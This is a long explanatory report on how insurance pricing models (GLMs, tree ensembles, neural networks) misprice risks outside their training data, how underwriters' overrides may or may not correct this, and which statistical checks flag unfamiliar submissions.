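# Insurance pricing models outside their training data, and whether human overrides correct them

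## How an insurance price is made and when a risk falls outside the model's data

A rating model is a formula or algorithm that turns facts about a risk into an insurance price. The "risk" is whatever the customer wants to insure, such as a house, a fleet of vans, or a nurse's liability to patients. An insurer fits the model to its past policies and the claims that followed, then applies it to new customers. In most car and home insurance, the customer pays the model's price. In commercial insurance, which covers businesses and professionals, an employee called an underwriter often reviews the request first and may override the model by replacing or adjusting its price.

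Rating models return a price for almost any customer whose details fit the form, including customers unlike any in the data. For example, a firm may have no claims record, or may want cover against a loss that no insurer covered when the data was collected. The resulting price looks like any other. A person who overrides it may correct it or make it worse, and very little of the evidence on which happens comes from underwriters pricing unfamiliar risks.

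### From application to charged price

*Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a standard textbook for actuaries, includes a rating plan for a fictional insurer that covers nurses against malpractice claims. Suppose a self-employed obstetric nurse applies to this insurer. Her submission (the request for a quote and its supporting information) gives her specialty, her hours, where she practises and how much cover she wants.

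The price starts from expected claims, which are frequency multiplied by severity. Frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of insured units (here, nurses insured for a year), and severity is the average cost of a claim. If two in every hundred self-employed nurses in ordinary family practice face a claim each year, and a claim costs $108,000 on average, including handling, expected claims are 0.02 × $108,000 = $2,160 per nurse. Issuing and servicing the policy adds $240, for a total of $2,400. Commission, taxes and similar costs take 15% of the premium and profit takes 5%, so the remaining 80% has to cover the $2,400, and the price is $2,400 / 0.80 = $3,000. This matches the textbook's base rate for a self-employed nurse because the claim figures and the $240 were invented to produce it. The 15% and 5% come from another example in the textbook.

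Rating factors then adjust the base price. The plan has a factor of 1.30 for obstetrics and 1.25 for the territory where this nurse works, and her other answers all have a factor of 1.00. The technical price is therefore $3,000 × 1.30 × 1.25 = $4,875, which is the model's figure for expected claims plus expenses and profit margin.

Most insurance rating plans multiply in this way, and Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, show where the factors come from. The usual tool is a generalized linear model, or GLM, which relates the expected claims μ of a risk to its features x₁ … xₚ. In the form that insurers favour,

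ln μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ.

Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product, μ = e^β₀ × e^(β₁x₁) × … × e^(βₚxₚ), so each feature contributes one multiplier. A factor of 1.30 for obstetrics corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.262. To estimate the two factors in the example, an insurer needs data on enough obstetric nurses and enough nurses in the territory, but it can do so even if none of the obstetric nurses work in that territory.

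The underwriter adjusts the price last. The textbook plan allows a debit (a surcharge) of up to 25% for a high-risk workplace such as a surgical centre and a credit (a discount) of up to 25% for continuing education, and it caps the total adjustment at 25% in either direction. If the underwriter applies a net debit of 10%, the price comes to $5,362.50, which the plan rounds to $5,363.

Some insurers add a stage between the technical premium and the price charged. In *Simplifying commercial property insurance pricing using UnderwriteIQ for granular insights and transparency*, a product description from the software vendor Moody's, Li separates the technical premium from a "corporate" premium, the standard rate that the company files or publishes after allowing for competition. The underwriter works from the corporate premium. The gap between the technical and charged price is therefore partly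 company policy, and anyone measuring overrides has to subtract that part first.

The figure of $5,363 doesn't show how many obstetric nurses the 1.30 factor is based on. The same plan has a row for "all other specialties", with a factor of 1.05. A nurse who advises patients only by video, through an app launched last spring, would fall under that row, and the plan would give a price of $3,000 × 1.05 × 1.25, or $3,938 to the nearest dollar. *Ratemaking* (2001), a textbook from the Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for actuaries in this field, warns readers not to confuse a rate manual's precision with its accuracy, which only later losses can establish.

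### What the underwriter can change

*The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters* (Larzelere, 2021), a thesis by an underwriter with about thirty years' experience, divides the job into choosing risks, pricing them and setting the terms of the contract. Written guidelines bind a whole department, and a letter of authority sets limits for each individual, usually according to experience. Guidelines might allow a credit of up to 10%, but the underwriter should grant it only if the risk deserves it, and the company pays the underwriter to make that judgement. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Underwriters*, software typically recommends a premium and the underwriter reviews it; the recommendation is usually enough for simple policies, while complicated ones need more analysis.

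Vaughn explains in *Commercial Lines Price Monitoring* that American personal insurance plans use many rating variables and set a single premium for each customer, whereas commercial plans use fewer variables and leave more to human judgement.

An underwriter can intervene in several ways. A referral is a rule that sends a submission to an underwriter instead of pricing it automatically. Werner and Modlin's example is a household with two or more losses in the past twelve months. A referral guarantees a review, but the price stays the same unless the underwriter changes it. A schedule credit or debit is a percentage adjustment for features that the rating plan does not capture. Vaughn puts the maximum at plus or minus 40% in many American states, of which 10 points might depend on something as indefinite as the quality of the customer's management. In a full override, the underwriter replaces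 the model's price with another. Regulators allow a formal version of this, called (a)-rating, for certain commercial classes, such as those with members too varied or data too sparse to support a manual rate. The underwriter can also refuse to quote.

Many insurance groups own several companies with different rate levels, so moving a customer from one to another changes the price without any recorded credit or debit. An underwriter can also leave the price alone and exclude the worrying part of the risk from the cover.

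The caps limit how far an underwriter can correct the price of an unfamiliar risk. If the obstetric nurse's true expected claims justified a price of $9,750, twice the technical price, the largest debit the plan permits would raise her price to $6,094, closing only a quarter of the gap. Schedule rating suits small corrections to a model that is roughly right. An underwriter who believes the model is wrong by a factor of two needs to override the price fully or refuse the risk, and may not have the authority to do either.

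Underwriters also adjust prices for reasons other than their view of expected claims. Vaughn describes a hypothetical insurer that wins approval to raise its commercial car rates in Maine by 10%. Its underwriters had been giving an average credit of 10%, and competition now pushes them to 15%, so prices rise by only 3.9% (1.10 × 0.85 / 0.90 − 1). The underwriters have learned nothing new about Maine's drivers, but someone who saw only a record of the credits could not tell whether they were responding to competition or thought the model's prices were too high.

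### Three kinds of unfamiliar risk

A risk lies outside the training population when the model's data did not cover its features, or did not cover the way it produces claims. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

The simplest case is a familiar feature with an unfamiliar value. Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025), in *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, describe an insurer that used to exclude coastal houses and then starts to accept them. The model has geographic variables, so it will price a coastal house, but only by extending patterns from inland houses. Their other example is a Ferrari, whose value and engine size are far from the rest of a car portfolio. They mostly discuss how one such car affects the fitted coefficients, but the next Ferrari is also hard to price because the model has little data on similar cars. A combination of familiar values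 can also be new. The obstetric nurse may be the first in her territory even though the insurer has plenty of data on both obstetrics and the territory, and her price then depends on the assumption that the effects of the two factors multiply.

An insurer can also know a class well but lack data on the customer, as with a new haulage firm that runs ordinary lorries on ordinary routes. Commercial insurers normally adjust the manual rate for a firm's own claims history, a step called experience rating. In one of Vaughn's examples, a $1,000 manual rate becomes $945 after a 10% schedule credit and a 5% experience debit. The new firm has no claims history, so its credibility, the weight an insurer gives to a risk's own record against the class average, is zero. Leaving its experience factor at 1.00 treats it as average for its class. Chalk and colleagues list the same method, filling a gap with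 the mean, among the standard repairs for missing data, and they add that it matters whether values go missing at random. Here they don't, because the firms without a record are mostly young, and a young haulier may well differ from an established one.

The remaining case is a new kind of loss. Larzelere lists autonomous driving, the gig economy and cyber risk among the emerging exposures, and cyber risk now has its own insurance market. A courier company, for example, might replace its drivers with self-driving vans. A commercial vehicle plan uses territory, vehicle weight and radius of use, and the company's values for all three could be ordinary. But its claims could come from a software fault that affects every van on the same morning. A check of the form alone would pass this submission, while an underwriter who had read about the self-driving vans in the covering letter might not pass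 it.

### Covariate shift and concept drift

Statisticians describe such changes at the level of whole populations, using X for the features of a risk and Y for its claims. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of risks, P(X), while the distribution of claims given the features, P(Y | X), stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich (2025) apply these ideas to insurance pricing in *Model Monitoring*. They call covariate shift "virtual drift" and concept drift "real concept drift", and caution that the literature uses the names inconsistently.

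Their notation helps to show why a model can fail in either case. Let μ(x) be the true expected claims for a risk with features x, and μ̂(x) the model's estimate. The average error over a portfolio is

Σ p(x) [μ̂(x) − μ(x)],

where p(x) is the share of policies with features x. Concept drift changes μ. Covariate shift changes only p, and would do no harm if μ̂ were right everywhere. But it is not right everywhere, and as Brauer and colleagues point out, performance falls when new business arrives in regions where the model was poor to begin with.

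Chalk and colleagues consider well-built GLMs fairly robust to ordinary changes of mix, such as a larger share of young drivers. They worry more about small segments that the model prices badly. Suppose every policy has the same expected claims, and the model prices 95% of them correctly but sets premiums 40% too low for the other 5%. Total premium is then 2% short, which is easy to overlook. But the low premiums attract more of the underpriced customers. Once they make up 30% of the portfolio, the shortfall is 12%, even though the model's coefficients and each customer's risk are unchanged. Cross-validation, the usual check of a model against past policies held back from fitting, would have missed this because it averages over the old mix.

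In concept drift, the features on the form keep their meaning, but the claims associated with them change. As examples, the same paper suggests young drivers who become more dangerous as phones distract them, and occupations whose relative risk changed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The coastal house is an extreme case of covariate shift because the training data contained no examples with similar features. The self-driving vans are closest to concept drift because their recorded features are ordinary but their claims are unusual. If the insurer's form recorded that the vans had no driver, they would count as covariate shift, so the classification depends partly on what the insurer asks. The firm without a record fits neither term well because some of its input data is missing.

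An insurer can also look for covariate shift earlier than it can confirm concept drift. It has X on the day of the quote, before it sells anything, but it learns Y later, sometimes much later. In Larzelere's invented example, a driver is injured in a snowplough accident, the driver's lawyers first write three years later, and the claim is still open three years after that. An underwriter who suspects concept drift in a new submission has to reason from how the loss would happen, because the claims that could confirm the suspicion do not exist yet.

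### What an override has to get right

To improve on the model's price, an underwriter has to notice that the model does not fit the submission, then judge whether the price is too high or too low, and by how much. An underwriter can have one of these abilities without the others. It takes little expertise to see that the video-only nurse does not fit any row of the rating plan. It is much harder to tell whether she is riskier than a nurse on a ward, because she performs no procedures but also cannot physically examine anyone.

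Let m be the technical price, t the price that the risk's true expected claims would justify, and a the underwriter's adjustment, so that the charged price is m + a. The override reduces mispricing when |m + a − t| < |m − t|, which is true exactly when a has the same sign as t − m and is less than twice as large. The underwriter therefore has to get the direction right but can be well off on the size. If the obstetric nurse should pay $7,000 and the model gives $4,875, any surcharge below $4,250 helps, while any discount hurts. If the model's price is already right, any adjustment makes it worse, so an underwriter who overrides too freely can lose on familiar risks whatever was gained on unfamiliar ones.

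The forms of intervention require different amounts of skill. A referral rule only has to identify doubtful submissions. Refusing a risk takes little more skill, but the insurer loses the sale. To apply a schedule debit, an underwriter must also judge the direction of the model's error correctly, though the cap limits the harm from misjudging its size. A full override requires the underwriter to identify the doubtful submission and judge both the direction and the size of the error, and it can do the most good or harm.

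Checking any of this against results is hard because t can't be observed. If the video nurses' true claim rate were 4% a year and the model assumed 2%, an insurer with a hundred of them would have about a one in four chance of seeing two claims or fewer in the first year. Because individual outcomes reveal very little about t, evidence has to come from groups of policies, usually through the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premium.

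That evidence would need to show whether, for a submission outside the training population, the price charged after an override is closer than the technical price to what the risk's expected claims would justify. Testing this directly would require both prices, a record made at the time of the quote that the risk was unfamiliar, and several years of claims. The textbooks and manuals on pricing don't provide such data. Vaughn writes that discretionary rating lets the underwriter match premium to exposure "if properly utilized", which explains the purpose of the tools but not how well people use them. Even a complete file would contain no claims for submissions that the underwriter refused or priced so high that the customer went elsewhere, so the insurer couldn't compare those decisions with actual claims.

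## Theory: why a model gives a precise price for a risk it has never seen

An insurer needs to know how badly it has priced an unfamiliar risk before claims arrive, and it can work out part of the answer from the model's mathematics. Past claims keep the model's price close to the true expected cost within the range of the data, but outside that range the price depends mostly on the type of formula the insurer chose. Most of the research on this comes from statistics and computer science. It shows what sort of error an override would have to correct, but none of it measures what underwriters do with the resulting prices.

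### Beyond the largest customer

An invented insurer has business customers with revenues of $1 million to $50 million. In its data, expected claims rise with revenue to the power 0.6, so doubling the revenue multiplies claims by about 1.5. A firm at the top of the range has expected claims of $100,000 a year. A firm with revenue of $2 billion, 40 times the largest customer's, asks for a quote. Suppose the power falls to 0.3 above $50 million, perhaps because very large firms spend more on safety. The insurer has no way of knowing this. The right multiple is 40^0.3, or about 3.0, which puts the new firm's expected claims at $302,000 a year.

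For a GLM with a log link, Goldburd and colleagues recommend taking the logarithm of most continuous variables before fitting. The coefficient then becomes a power: μ = e^β₀ × x^β₁. In their example, a coefficient of 0.62 on the amount insured means a $200,000 property has 2^0.62 = 1.54 times the expected claims of a $100,000 one. The same arithmetic gives the $2 billion firm a multiple of 40^0.6, or about 9.1. The GLM extends its single slope for revenue to this firm, so it predicts claims of $915,000, three times too much.

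Taking the logarithm of revenue is a rule of thumb, as they acknowledge. If the actuary used revenue itself, the fitted curve would be exponential, and a curve that matched the claims of both the smallest and the largest existing customers would give the new firm a multiple 41 digits long. Nobody would send out that quote, but a multiple of 9.1 looks plausible for such a large firm.

A regression tree instead divides the training data at a threshold, such as revenue of $20 million, divides the resulting groups again, and predicts the average claims of each final group. The candidate thresholds are midpoints between training samples, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains, so even the highest one lies below the largest customer in the data. The $2 billion firm therefore falls into the same group as the $50 million firm. Its multiple is 1 and its predicted claims are about $100,000,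 a third of the right amount.

Insurers that use trees usually combine many of them. A random forest averages its trees and a boosted model adds them up, but the average or sum of flat lines is still flat. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) shows that a forest's prediction is always a weighted average of outcomes in the training data, so it cannot leave their range. In forecasting the coming year's corn yields from earlier years, the forest did no better than linear regression. Astronomers found the same limit in *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), which uses a forest to predict the size of planets. When they lowered only the temperature of one planet's star, the predicted radius stopped changing below 4,500 kelvin and stayed the same outside the range of the data.

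Some newer designs avoid the flat line. In *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024), the trees set the parameters of a forecasting equation, whose forecasts can go beyond past values even if its parameters cannot. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes a tree that relies more on a second model, and reports more uncertainty, the further a case is from the training data. Far from the data, though, the central prediction returns to an assumption made before fitting, so the main gain is a more realistic margin of error.

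Neural networks are harder to predict. A network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a fixed curve called an activation function. The popular ReLU function is zero up to a threshold and a straight line above it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that an idealised two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line in any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks, predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training data, and a straight line explained more than 99% of their variation.

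Their networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. The square root is relevant here because its power of 0.5 is close to the invented insurer's 0.6. The networks extrapolated straight-line relationships well, but only if the training data varied in every direction. If a feature was constant throughout training, the predictions went wrong when it changed. An insurer's data has such a constant feature if all its vans have had human drivers.

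The result also depends on how the actuary sets up the network. If a ReLU network takes revenue in dollars, predicts claims in dollars and continues its slope at $50 million, the multiple is 1 + 0.6 × 39 = 24.4. If it uses the logarithms of both, the multiple is 9.1, as in the GLM. The two networks could fit the existing customers about equally well.

| Model | Multiple for the $2 billion firm | Predicted claims divided by true expected claims |
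|---|---|---|
| GLM with log link and logged revenue | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Tree, random forest or boosted trees | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| ReLU network, revenue and claims in dollars | 24.4 | 8.1 |
| ReLU network, logarithms of both | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| True relationship (invented) | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3, where its maximum is 9. A network with sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU units, which level off in only one direction, kept growing on both sides, but in nearly straight lines, and at x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. The researchers also discuss earlier experiments in which networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant close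 to the best single guess for the whole training set. They consider this failure more dangerous in one respect, because a mid-range value arouses less suspicion. An insurance model that failed this way would give an average price to a risk that may be very different from the average.

Rocha and colleagues set two conditions for a model to be right outside its data. Its form must be able to express the true relationship, and the data must be enough to identify it. The invented insurer fails the second condition. An actuary could easily write a GLM with a bend at $50 million, but the insurer has no customers above the bend from which to estimate the new slope.

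A model that fits better within its training data can still misprice risks outside it. Israni, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Dual evaluation of performance and fairness from machine learning models*, compared the GLM with several machine-learning models on two sets of motor policies, and the GLM did significantly worse on most measures. That is a good reason to consider tree-based models for ordinary motorists, but an insurer that switched on this evidence could go from overcharging the $2 billion firm threefold to undercharging it threefold. Regular refitting doesn't remove the error either. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, note that models need regular updates because short contracts make the data shift quickly, but that a refitted log-link GLM keeps its log-linear assumption.

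### What a confidence interval covers

Statistical software reports a standard error with each coefficient of a GLM, but this error can be small even when the price is badly wrong. Suppose the standard error on the revenue slope is 0.02. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.02, or about 0.561 to 0.639. Raising 40 to these powers gives an interval for the multiple of about 7.9 to 10.6, far above the true multiple of 3.0.

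The software computes the interval correctly, but the interval covers only sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of claims. Goldburd and colleagues explain the standard error as how much the coefficient would vary if an actuary repeatedly collected datasets of the same size and fitted the same specification to each. This calculation assumes that the specification is right, including that one slope applies at every level of revenue. If that assumption is wrong, the model also has an error of form, which the interval does not include.

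More data of the same kind can make the interval more misleading. With four times as many small and medium-sized firms, the standard error would fall to about 0.01 and the interval for the multiple would narrow to between 8.5 and 9.8. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) makes the general point that a model of the wrong form stays biased even with infinite data. Flexible models such as forests can avoid a wrong form, but they need regularisation, which limits the fit to keep the model from following noise. Regularisation adds its own bias, which can be small where data are plentiful and large where they are sparse.

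Refitting a tree-based model to resampled customers, another common way to measure uncertainty, would be no more informative. Every refitted model would be flat above roughly $50 million, so they would all predict about $100,000.

An interval that allowed for error in the model's form would require a judgement about how the slope might change. An actuary might be willing to say only that claims grow no faster than revenue and do not shrink as revenue rises. The slope above $50 million could then be anything from 0 to 1, and the multiple anything from 1 to 40. The data on smaller firms cannot narrow that range, but an underwriter might be able to narrow it considerably if they know how large firms manage their risks or have seen another insurer's results for them.

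### Unfamiliar risks that look ordinary to the model

A simple range check would catch revenue of $2 billion on the form. Other unfamiliar risks are harder to catch because they lose their distinguishing features before the model calculates a price.

This can happen because of how categories are coded. GLM software turns a variable such as vehicle type into columns of 0s and 1s, one for each category except the base level. In an example from Goldburd and colleagues, the types are sedan, SUV, truck and van, and sedan is the base, so a sedan has 0 in all three columns. If the pricing system also enters 0 in every column when it doesn't recognise a type, it will price an electric cargo tricycle as a sedan. Similarly, a network that learns a separate set of numbers for each category has no fitted numbers for a new one, so someone has to choose a default.

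Chalk and colleagues discuss the problem for aircraft insurance, where the make of aircraft is a rating variable with thousands of categories. They give each make's own experience a credibility of n / (n + 500), where n is the number of records for that make. A make with 500 records gets half its price adjustment from its own experience. A make with ten records gets 2%, so its factor is only 1.02 even if its claims have been twice the average.

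A factor of 1.00 can therefore mean either that the insurer has plenty of data showing that the make is average or that it knows almost nothing about the make. Software can make this worse. Chalk and colleagues found that one package's formula, at some settings, gave about 25% of the weight to a make's own data even as the number of records approached zero.

For a completely new make, they warn of "massive adverse selection" and recommend that the system refuse to quote and alert staff, who can choose a factor by comparing the aircraft with similar makes. This is in effect a referral followed by an override, but they do not test whether the chosen factors are accurate. For makes with little data, they also suggest charging a higher percentile of the predicted range instead of the mean. That would protect an insurer against sampling error, but in the revenue example the upper end of the GLM's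 interval is further from the truth than the middle.

Blanks on a form can have a similar effect. A presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2017) describes a manufacturer that reports a sprinkler system and gets a preferred rate of 5.0, while another that has no sprinklers and leaves the question blank might get the "average" rate of 7.5. If half of all manufacturers have sprinklers, an average of 7.5 implies a rate of 10.0 for those without, so the second firm pays 25% less than that. As with the new haulage firms, the gaps are not random, because firms with sprinklers have an incentive to report them. A system may also treat a blank claims history as a history without claims.

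The last way a model can price an unseen risk is by applying factors from an old kind of loss to a new one. Suppose an insurer adds cover for software failure to its policies for self-driving vans and charges 10% of the ordinary vehicle premium for it. A van that travels long distances has a factor of 1.5 for its radius of use, so its owner also pays 50% more for the software cover. Distance may predict collisions well, but a faulty update could disable a van that never leaves town just as easily. Even if the 10% is right on average, the price might be wrong for almost every customer.

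### Which quotes become policies

An insurer's gains on the customers it overcharges don't offset its losses on those it undercharges, because customers choose whether to buy. Those who accept its price tend to be the ones for whom it is too low, which is called adverse selection.

Brauer and colleagues describe a useful standard for a pricing model: each group of customers given the same price should, on average, pay for its own claims. Suppose an insurer quotes two firms $10,000 each, when the right prices are $7,000 and $13,000. The pair meets the standard because the errors average zero. But a competitor with better information offers the first firm $7,000, and the firm leaves. The insurer keeps the second firm at $3,000 less than the right price. If claims should make up 70% of a correct premium, the insurer's expected loss ratio on the remaining policy is 91%.

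This happens even when customers have no special knowledge of their own risk, as long as they compare quotes. The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), a group of actuaries, simulated a market in which every insurer aims for a loss ratio of 70% and makes unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 10%. The customer always takes the cheapest quote. The loss ratio is 70% with one insurer, 74.2% with two and 82.8% with ten. It rises because the insurer that wins the customer is usually the one that has underestimated the risk most, an effect known as the winner's curse.

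The working party also gives a formula. With N insurers, the cheapest quote is on average ξ standard deviations below the mean quote, where ξ depends only on N. The expected loss ratio is therefore

70% / (1 − ξ × cv),

where cv is the standard deviation of the quotes divided by their mean. For ten insurers, ξ is about 1.54. If the errors were 30% instead of 10%, as they might well be for a risk that none of the insurers knew, the loss ratio would be about 130%. An unfamiliar risk can thus lose money for the insurer that wins it even if the market as a whole prices it correctly on average.

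To estimate how large the effect might be, the working party collected real household insurance quotes from 39 insurers. It assumed that customers always bought the cheapest policy and that claims did not depend on the insurer. As the number of competing insurers increased from 1 to 39, the modelled loss ratio rose from 60% to 97%. The whole rise cannot be attributed to pricing error, because the purchases were hypothetical and some insurers may have quoted low on purpose.

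Selection is probably weaker in much of commercial insurance, where price is not the only consideration. Of 33 brokers the working party surveyed, 11 said they always placed business with the cheapest insurer and 20 said they did so only sometimes. On an auction website for vehicle fleets, though, the lowest bid won about 90% of the time.

Insurers in a stable market can partly correct for the winner's curse without noticing it. Their data come from policies they have sold, including the ones they underpriced, and they raise their rates in response. With an unfamiliar risk, they have no past sales to learn this correction from.

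Tests on past data may give no warning either. Bastani and colleagues assigned refugees to cities in a simulation where no method of placement could raise employment. When they used the same predictive model to choose the placements and to estimate the benefit, the estimated gain was around 60%. The method had selected placements whose predictions were too optimistic, much as customers select quotes that are too low. Their theoretical examples show that this can happen even when a model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on data held back from fitting.

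In the revenue example, the GLM and the tree are wrong by the same factor in opposite directions. The insurer using the GLM quotes the $2 billion firm three times the right price, so the firm goes elsewhere and the insurer never sees the claims that would have exposed its mistake. The insurer using the tree sells the policy for a third of the right price, and its expected loss ratio is about 212% instead of 70%.

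Selection also acts on the underwriters' own errors. Suppose underwriters at all ten insurers in the working party's simulation adjust their quotes at random, with an average adjustment of zero and a standard deviation of 10%. If these errors are independent of the models' errors, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1%. The formula then gives a loss ratio of 89.5%, compared with 82.7% without the adjustments. To lower the loss ratio, the underwriters would have to raise prices mainly where the models had set them too low.

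## Statistical tests for spotting unfamiliar submissions

An insurer can look for unfamiliar risks at two stages. When a submission arrives, software can compare it with the training data and refer it to an underwriter if it looks too different. Much later, once claims have come in, the insurer can use them to test whether the model still works across a whole portfolio. Only the first check can prompt an override before the customer buys.

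Most of the evidence on checks of single submissions comes from outside insurance. It measures how often software flags the right cases, not whether underwriters then price those cases better.

### Checks on a single submission

The simplest check looks at each answer on the form separately and refers the submission if a number lies outside the range of the training data or a category appears in too few training policies (say, fewer than 30). This would catch the firm with revenue of $2 billion. It would also catch the electric cargo tricycle, as long as the check ran before the pricing system changed the unknown vehicle type to a sedan.

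A range check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance can pick these up because it allows for the way features vary together:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

Here x lists the submission's features, m lists their averages in the training data, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair moves together. With only two features, lying a and b standard deviations from their averages and having a correlation of r, the formula becomes

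D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose the features are revenue and number of employees, and their correlation r is 0.9. A firm 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 2.4, while a firm 1.5 above on revenue and 1.5 below on employees has a D² of 45. Neither the revenue nor the headcount is unusual alone, but very few firms earn so much with so few staff. If the features followed a normal distribution, only 1% of customers would have a D² above 9.2.

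Leverage, which most regression software reports, gives the same information as the Mahalanobis distance D. A submission's leverage is h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x contains its features, X contains those of the training policies, and both include a 1 for the intercept. For n training policies, h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1). In ordinary linear regression, the sampling variance of a prediction is proportional to h, so high leverage means a wide confidence interval. Both measures can fail when customers form separate clusters. If an insurer covers small shops and large factories, a medium-sized workshop may be close to the average of the two but unlike any actual customer. The workshop's average distance to the ten nearest training policies would reveal the gap.

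Another method is to train a classifier to tell old business from new. The insurer pools its training policies with recent submissions, labels each row "old" or "new", and fits a model that predicts the label from the features. This requires no claims. If the classifier can't beat guessing, the mix of customers has probably not changed much. If it can, Bayes' rule turns its probabilities into a density ratio:

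w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x) = (n_old / n_new) × P(new | x) / P(old | x).

With 100,000 old policies and 5,000 new submissions, a submission that the classifier gives a 50% chance of being new has a ratio of 20, meaning that risks like it are 20 times as common in the new business as in the old. The insurance software blog Burning Cost recommends this method to a motor insurer that has bought another company's portfolio, though its formula mistakenly inverts the ratio of the two counts. The classifier has to be trained on a batch of similar new submissions, so the method suits a new broker or region better than a single unusual submission.

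An insurer can also fit several models and see whether they agree. If M models give estimates μ̂₁(x) … μ̂_M(x) with an average of μ̄(x), the spread is

s(x) = √[ Σ (μ̂ₖ(x) − μ̄(x))² / M ].

If five models give estimates of $80,000, $90,000, $100,000, $120,000 and $160,000 for the same submission, the standard deviation is about $28,000, or a quarter of the average. A spread that wide is a good reason to refer the submission, but a narrow spread is little evidence that the estimates are right, since tree-based models all predict constant values beyond the range of their training data and can agree on the same wrong figure.

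### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns any model's estimate into an interval with a guaranteed success rate. The insurer sets aside n policies that it did not use for fitting and calculates the model's error on each, sᵢ = |yᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ)|, where yᵢ is the actual claims cost and μ̂(xᵢ) is the model's estimate. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as q. The 95% interval for a new customer is then μ̂(x) ± q. For 999 policies, q is the 950th smallest error. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) describes a version for insurance pricing that widens the interval where claims vary more and cuts off its lower end at zero.

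The guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem* (2025) defines observations as exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The new customer's error is then equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks by size, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 950. An unfamiliar risk isn't exchangeable with past customers, so the guarantee doesn't hold for the submissions where insurers most need it.

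Even a valid interval is little help in judging the price, because it covers a customer's actual claims, not their expected claims. The nurses in the earlier example each have a 2% chance of a $108,000 claim. If the model correctly predicts $2,160 for each, its error is $2,160 for the roughly 98% who have no claim, so q is $2,160 and the interval runs from $0 to $4,320. If the model also predicts $2,160 for video-only nurses, whose true claim rate is 4%, the interval still contains the outcome for 96% of them, even though the predicted cost is half what it should be.

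If only the mix of customers has changed, the density ratio can restore the guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes the method, which weights each past error by w(xᵢ) before choosing q. The guarantee holds if the weights are known, but an insurer has to estimate them. The total weight also includes the new submission's own weight. If that exceeds 5% of the total, the method returns an infinite interval because no finite one can reach 95% coverage. With 999 past policies of weight 1, this happens when w(x) passes about 53. An insurer could treat an infinite interval as a reason to refer the submission.

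### Benchmark results

Almost every new submission comes from a customer who was not in the training data, and most of these customers are ordinary, so a useful detector has to let them through. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested 17 detectors on this problem, using 14 tables of data. The underlying task was to sort cases into categories, such as types of hand gesture, rather than to predict costs. The researchers left one category out of the training data, then tested the detectors on cases that all came from new people, groups or periods, some in known categories and some in the missing one. The insurance equivalent would be to pass a new haulage firm with ordinary lorries and flag a new courier with self-driving vans.

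Each detector's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case from the missing category as stranger than a random case from a known one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | AUROC | Known cases wrongly flagged when it catches 95% of the missing category |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 56.6% | 68.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2% | 63.9% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 74.2% | 59.1% |
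| CCD, the researchers' method | 81.8% | 50.3% |

The model's own confidence was a poor guide to whether a gesture was unfamiliar. On the gesture data, its median confidence was 0.76 for the gesture missing from its training data, higher than the 0.51 for known gestures by new people. For known gestures by familiar people, the median was 0.98.

Wu and colleagues also found that the usual test overstates how well detectors perform. When they drew the known cases at random, so that the same people appeared in training and testing, the AUROC of eight detectors rose by 5 to 16 points on six of the tables. Their own method, CCD, deals with this by removing whole groups from the training data and scoring them as if they were new, which shows how unusual an ordinary newcomer looks. An insurer could do the same with whole brokers or regions. This would not fully solve the problem, since CCD did no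 better than guessing on its worst table.

Fourteen tables are also a small sample. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,446 datasets for testing outlier detectors, compared with 57 in the previous standard collection. It keeps statistical outliers separate from real-world anomalies that differ in meaning, a distinction that matters for insurers too.

The closest benchmark to pricing for prediction intervals comes from engineering, where models also predict quantities. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven datasets. They trained models on one set of conditions and tested them on others, such as concrete older than any in the training data. On familiar conditions, the 95% intervals from conformal methods contained the true value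 at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, intervals from the 11 methods that always gave one contained the true value, on average, 40% to 75% of the time.

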